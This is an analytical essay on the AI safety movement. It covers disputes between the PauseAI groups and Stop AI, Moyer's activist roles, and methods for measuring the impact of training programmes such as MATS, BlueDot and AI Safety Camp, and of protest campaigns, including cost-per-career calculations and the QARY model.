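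Groups that share a name can damage each other's reputations even when they are legally separate. One person who later joined PauseAI in Britain had hesitated because they thought PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. One commenter proposed that a funder pay Elmore to give the name to PauseAI Global and start a group with a more combative name. Elmore's organisation and PauseAI Global were both still using the PauseAI name in October. Before sharing a name, groups should agree in writing who can keep it if they fall out.

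Campaigns divide more clearly over rules about illegal action. PauseAI does not allow direct action such as blockades. Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, so they founded Stop AI. Its members have blocked entrances and chained doors shut, and some faced trial over protests at OpenAI's headquarters. In November 2025 an investigator for Stop AI's public defender walked on stage to serve Altman with a subpoena for the trial, and Stop AI took credit. These actions were non-violent, and it would be unfair to equate them with firebombing. But a volunteer with a visa or a government job could lose a great deal by taking part, so a group should say plainly which laws it expects people to obey.

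Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, offered a way to see such differences as useful. He thought that durable movements need people in four roles, and that they stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. PauseAI applies his scheme to AI safety like this:

| Role | What people in it do | PauseAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make concern about it normal | The wider public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
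| Reformer | Brief officials and draft policy inside institutions | ControlAI and MIRI, a research institute |
| Change agent | Organise citizens and build coalitions | PauseAI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

The scheme works well for jobs that one organisation cannot combine. A policy adviser who needs a ministry's trust can't easily protest outside it, but a protest organiser can show the ministry that voters care. The commenter from CeSIA gave the French example of PauseAI publicly challenging the claims of Luc Julia, an influential AI sceptic. CeSIA would have found this difficult to do itself, but the commenter thought the challenge had made public debate more accurate.

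Real organisations don't always fit these roles. PauseAI classes MIRI as a reformer, but MIRI has promised to march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up. PauseAI's chapters brief politicians. Stop AI uses a rebel's methods, but until recently it talked about little except extinction, whereas PauseAI describes rebels as people who exploit general dislike of AI.

Moyer's scheme has no obvious place for a technical researcher trying to make AI controllable. PauseAI counts experts as citizens when they warn the public, but that role doesn't cover their research. A safety researcher at Anthropic is even harder to place, because she may be reforming the company while helping it succeed. The scheme also depends on everyone wanting roughly the same result. Belrose and Elmore were not playing different roles in one movement in 2023, because Belrose thought the movement's main demand would make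 things worse.

People can also use the idea of a useful rebel to excuse too much. Some commenters on the PauseAI split suggested that a harsh organisation makes a moderate one look reasonable. That claim needs support from evidence about earlier protests. It also requires outsiders to be able to tell the two organisations apart, and many cannot because both are called PauseAI.

### Countries with few researchers

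The divide seems weaker in some countries away from the main hubs. In Germany, PauseAI's main lobbyist does work similar to ControlAI's, and both organisations took part in the same event at the Bundestag in 2026. In France, the commenter from CeSIA thought PauseAI's closure would be a loss to the field, despite doubts about how fast a movement could grow.

One reason may be that campaigners are doing work nobody else has taken on. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, began contacting politicians in 2025 because he could not see better-connected people doing it. Another founder told a technical researcher that the chapter's meetings with politicians would not work without research like theirs to point to. Neither founder has much reason to keep campaigning and expertise separate.

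Campaigners outside the main hubs also have fewer people to offend. Elmore's criticism of AI company employees divides friends in San Francisco, where many safety researchers work at those companies or know someone who does. In a country without a leading AI company, the criticism may apply to only one former student who has moved to California.

This evidence comes mostly from comments beneath PauseAI's request for donations, where supporters were likely to comment favourably. France also has many AI researchers, so its example is better evidence about good relations between two organisations than about a shortage of experts. The dispute can also reach a small country through social media, as the hesitant British volunteer found.

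A bad relationship between campaigners and researchers could do more damage in a small country, because officials there may know only one or two people who work on AI safety. If a campaigner insults a minister, the minister may refuse to see researchers too. The two groups can remain independent and still tell each other which politicians they are meeting and what they plan to ask for.

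## Measuring what a group achieves

A donor choosing between a training course and a protest campaign will find plenty of figures from both, but most measure how active the organisers were. High attendance shows that an event appealed to people, and a newspaper article shows that a journalist found it interesting, but neither shows that anything changed afterwards. For example, PauseAI's sign-ups jumped in September 2026, but the crowds at San Francisco's protests got smaller. A course can also fill every seat with people who would have worked on AI safety anyway.

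The more informative measures are how many participants changed jobs, whether they stayed, and what they produced. For a campaign, the equivalent is a change it wanted in a law, a vote or a company practice. These results take months or years to appear and usually involve only a few people.

### What training programmes know about their alumni

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and ERA, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertising. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos gave a figure of 70% (58 of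 83) in a donation appeal.

MATS has published more about its results than most groups. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% said they worked on capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful.

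If the 72 alumni who replied were 46% of the total, there were about 157 in all. About 56 of those who replied were doing alignment work, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but it warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, a figure that combines people who were fairly confident with people who were guessing. And 30% said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway, so MATS may partly be measuring how well it chooses fellows. But motivated people can still need a mentor, and 72% of alumni said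 mentorship provided a significant part or most of the programme's value.

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The consultancy Arb Research did the work. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) discloses that Yagudin had attended the camp. Four of 24 survey respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable estimate.

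Organisers can avoid missing replies by looking up public profiles. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* traced 342 people it had offered places on a course that cost about £440 per student. It also checked what they were doing when they applied, and found that 18 already worked on AI safety. Looking only at their current jobs would have wrongly counted those 18 as successes. But even a before-and-after comparison credits the course with people who would have entered the field anyway because of ChatGPT's release.

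National groups have published little of this kind, and figures such as Condor Camp's cover only a handful of people. After Thomas-Walters's audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment that includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys asked people already in the field what had brought them there. In the 2023 survey, which had 329 respondents, 20% put 80,000 Hours among their four most important influences, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Their answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. The surveys don't count people who went to the same conferences and then did something else, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

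### Comparing participants with people who nearly got in

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an admission threshold. Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70. An applicant with 69 is probably about as able as one with 70. If those just above the threshold are much more likely than those just below it to work full time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably helped them.

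Most programmes already have applicants' scores and can find many of their outcomes on public profiles, but they would need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis to use the data this way. MATS's summer 2026 waiting list is an especially suitable comparison group because mentors had been willing to take everyone on it.

A small group could not measure by itself whether its programme leads more people to enter the field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who do, a study would need about 90 participants and a comparison group of about 90. Programmes could combine their data, although the pooled result would be less informative about any one of them.

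The method also measures the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and nobody comparable to those three gets rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Both points are reasonable. Her method would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it gives weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist at all.

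Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the strongest applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors, who volunteer their time, insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. He also wrote that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing its findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Coefficient, the largest funder, has better evidence than everyone else.

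Even a good comparison group doesn't account for the other applicants for a graduate's job. If an equally good person would have filled the post, the programme has helped its graduate but added nobody to the field. 80,000 Hours comes closest to addressing this by reporting 15 placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the person it hired. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers. Filling one of these roles is more likely to add someone to the field than placing another junior researcher. But Żurek warns that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable.

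### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to put very different programmes on one scale. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average machine-learning research scientist at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

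QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt,

where t is the number of years from now. The type of researcher determines s, so a professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. Ability is a, hours worked are h, relevance is r and productivity is p. The discount for later work is d, and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

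*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simple case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working on safety for 58 years. Without the programme, none of them would do relevant research. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The model then treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, because early researchers can do more to shape a new field. Applying only this discount to the simple case gives

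10 × 0.02 × ∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 0.57 QARYs,

or about 2.9 per $1 million, a twentieth of the original figure. With all the adjustments included, the model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9M | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student directly for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
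| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Funding a research scientist directly for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |

The model's builders called most of their inputs "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. They assumed the directly funded scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher. If the scientist were only five times as able, the result would fall to 85, well below the student group's. The model counts only technical research, so a national group would score nothing for persuading a minister to regulate AI.

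Later evaluations, such as those by MATS and Arb Research, have mostly counted people and publications instead. These counts are easier to check, but they treat a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one as equal. The model is still useful for finding out which assumptions a programme's value depends on.

### The cost of one additional career change

A small group can do a simpler version on one page. In this invented example, a group spends $120,000 and teaches 100 people. Five change careers, and half of them would have done so anyway:

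$120,000 / (5 × 0.5) = $48,000 per additional career change.

For comparison, a MATS fellow on a paid extension receives about $92,000 over a full year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Additional career changes | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | $48,000 |
| Ten people change careers | 5 | $24,000 |
| Two people change careers | 1 | $120,000 |
| 20% would have changed anyway | 4 | $30,000 |
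| 80% would have changed anyway | 1 | $120,000 |
| 90% would have changed anyway | 0.5 | $240,000 |
| Volunteers gave time worth $60,000 | 2.5 | $72,000 |
| Equally good applicants would have filled half the jobs | 1.25 | $96,000 |

The 90% row resembles 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot's courses made each of nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field. On that basis, 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. The 10% figure is illustrative, not measured, though it sounds cautious.

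Combining several unfavourable assumptions makes a much larger difference. Each additional career change costs $900,000 if the estimate includes volunteers' time, two people change careers, 80% would have done so anyway and half the jobs would have gone to equally good applicants. The figure falls to $15,000 if the estimate excludes volunteers' time, ten people change careers and only 20% would have done so anyway.

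Luck also affects a group's results. If, on average, 5% of its students change careers, about one in eight classes of 100 students would still have two or fewer who do, so a funder should not close a programme or double its budget because of one year's results.

The calculation also ignores people who change careers sooner than they otherwise would have. Kidd says speeding up career changes is MATS's main aim. In the example, suppose the 2.5 additional people each work on AI safety for five years, and the other 2.5 start a year earlier than they would have. The group has added 15 years of work, at a cost of $8,000 per year of work. If only the next two years matter, it has added 7.5 years, at a cost of $16,000 each.

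### What research on protest can tell campaigners

Campaigns are harder to measure this way, because a whole country experiences the same protest and there may be no similar country to compare it with. One solution is to compare places within a country that had different weather on the day of a protest. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) did this for the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain, which had nothing to do with local politics, kept people away in some places. Where the weather was dry, the rallies were larger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. This is good evidence that turnout itself can change politics.

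Tactics also matter. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near non-violent protests, whereas violence by protesters seems to have moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in six experiments that people were less likely to support a movement after reading about extreme tactics such as blocking roads.

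A disruptive group can still increase support for a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, found this in online experiments. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. The change was small and there was no comparison group, but it gives some support to the idea that Pull the Plug's disruptions could help PauseAI.

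No published study seems to measure the effect of AI protests on opinion or policy. The best evidence on messages comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the argument that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. But the experiments measured people's views just after reading, not whether they would vote differently or write to a politician.

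Campaigners should be careful about applying results from other movements. Tea Party supporters could vote for an existing party that wanted their votes, and television showed the brutality that civil rights marchers faced. A pause on AI would need agreement between governments, some of which don't answer to voters. Researchers also tend to study movements that became large.

The best-known rule in this area is Erica Chenoweth's finding that movements rarely fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. That finding is about campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, while the London march in February 2026 drew about 300.

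A campaign could run an experiment by choosing at random which politicians its volunteers contact first. Reliably detecting a doubling in the share of MPs who sign a statement, from 7% to 14%, would take about 300 MPs in each of two groups, which together make up nearly the whole House of Commons. A campaign would do better to measure a more common outcome, such as whether politicians accept a meeting, and test whether a letter from a constituent makes it more likely.

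When a policy changes, as with the new AI safety institutes, organisers usually have to use dates and documents to argue that they influenced it. Their case is more convincing if it shows that officials adopted a specific proposal nobody else was making than if it shows only that a meeting came before an announcement.

### Whether field-building has done more than research grants

Asya Bergal joined Coefficient Giving in 2021 and split her time between grants for technical research and for field-building, which Coefficient calls capacity-building. She later moved to field-building full time, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she argues that many people now joining organisations such as METR, Apollo and GovAI could found or help lead field-building organisations, and would achieve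 more there.

Her evidence is the multiplier argument, Coefficient's surveys and many conversations with people in the field. None of it compares the two kinds of grants on a common scale. She also works for the team whose importance she is describing. Her estimate is about the past, and she says opportunities for technical grants look significantly better now than they did in 2021.

The comparison is also difficult because several programmes can claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. He also credits his personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and the donors who provided Apollo's starting money. If all three were necessary, each can truthfully claim full credit for Apollo, and adding up their claims would count it three times. A research grant to Apollo would also fund work that makes MATS look successful.

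Other people in the field partly agree with Bergal. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks field-building has gone quite well and that MATS is at least competitive with Redwood's approach of doing research directly. But he doesn't know how many of the people Bergal has in mind could lead a field-building organisation. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the field does too little of this work, and wants researchers to spend more of their own time on it.

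**Helping AI companies.** One commenter on Bergal's post suggested that field-building may have done more harm than good if it deserves credit for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure (the organisation behind LessWrong), replied that anyone who counts this harm must also count the broad movement that made governments and researchers take the danger seriously. Habryka thinks some programmes are very good and others very bad, depending on whether they lead people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI.

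Later data from MATS support some of this worry. In its longer-term records, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, whereas the 2024 survey implied about 35 to one. The cohorts and definitions may differ, but the gap suggests that a survey of volunteers can miss bad outcomes. The commenter who gave the newer figure thought one additional safety researcher could offset about 100 additional capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety. MATS is clearly beneficial on that assumption, but someone who thinks safety research speeds up AI would reject it.

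Another commenter expected that about half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year, but she conceded that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students. The objection applies less to policy and communication, where newcomers can be useful without matching AI systems at research.

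**What people give up.** A third commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people may do more good by continuing that work. Counting every career change as a gain ignores the value of the work the person left.

Bergal's estimate is more plausible for 2021, when the field had few researchers, than for 2026, when thousands of fellows are competing for jobs. A funder could accept the estimate for 2021 and still refuse to fund another introductory course, but might support a programme that brings in experienced managers, who are scarcer.

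### Records a small group can keep

A group with one or two staff cannot run a large study, but it can keep records that make its claims possible to check:

- Each applicant's job and career plans when they apply, including those of rejected applicants, with permission to use the information for research.
- What the same people are doing 6 and 18 months later, from public profiles and a short email, with the number the group could not trace.
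- Total spending and volunteer hours.
- For each career change, the person's own account of what they would otherwise have done, and the employer's answer to whom it would otherwise have hired.
- Work that alumni have produced, with a link and a note of who used it.
- For policy work, what officials had proposed before the first meeting, what they did afterwards, and who else was asking for the same thing.
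- Bad results, such as alumni who went to work on capabilities or officials who stopped replying.

The group should write down what counts as an AI safety job before it looks anyone up, so that it can't widen the definition after a disappointing year. Checking 100 profiles at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. The group can have the profiles checked by someone who doesn't know which applicants it accepted, perhaps an organiser from a group in another country who needs the same favour.
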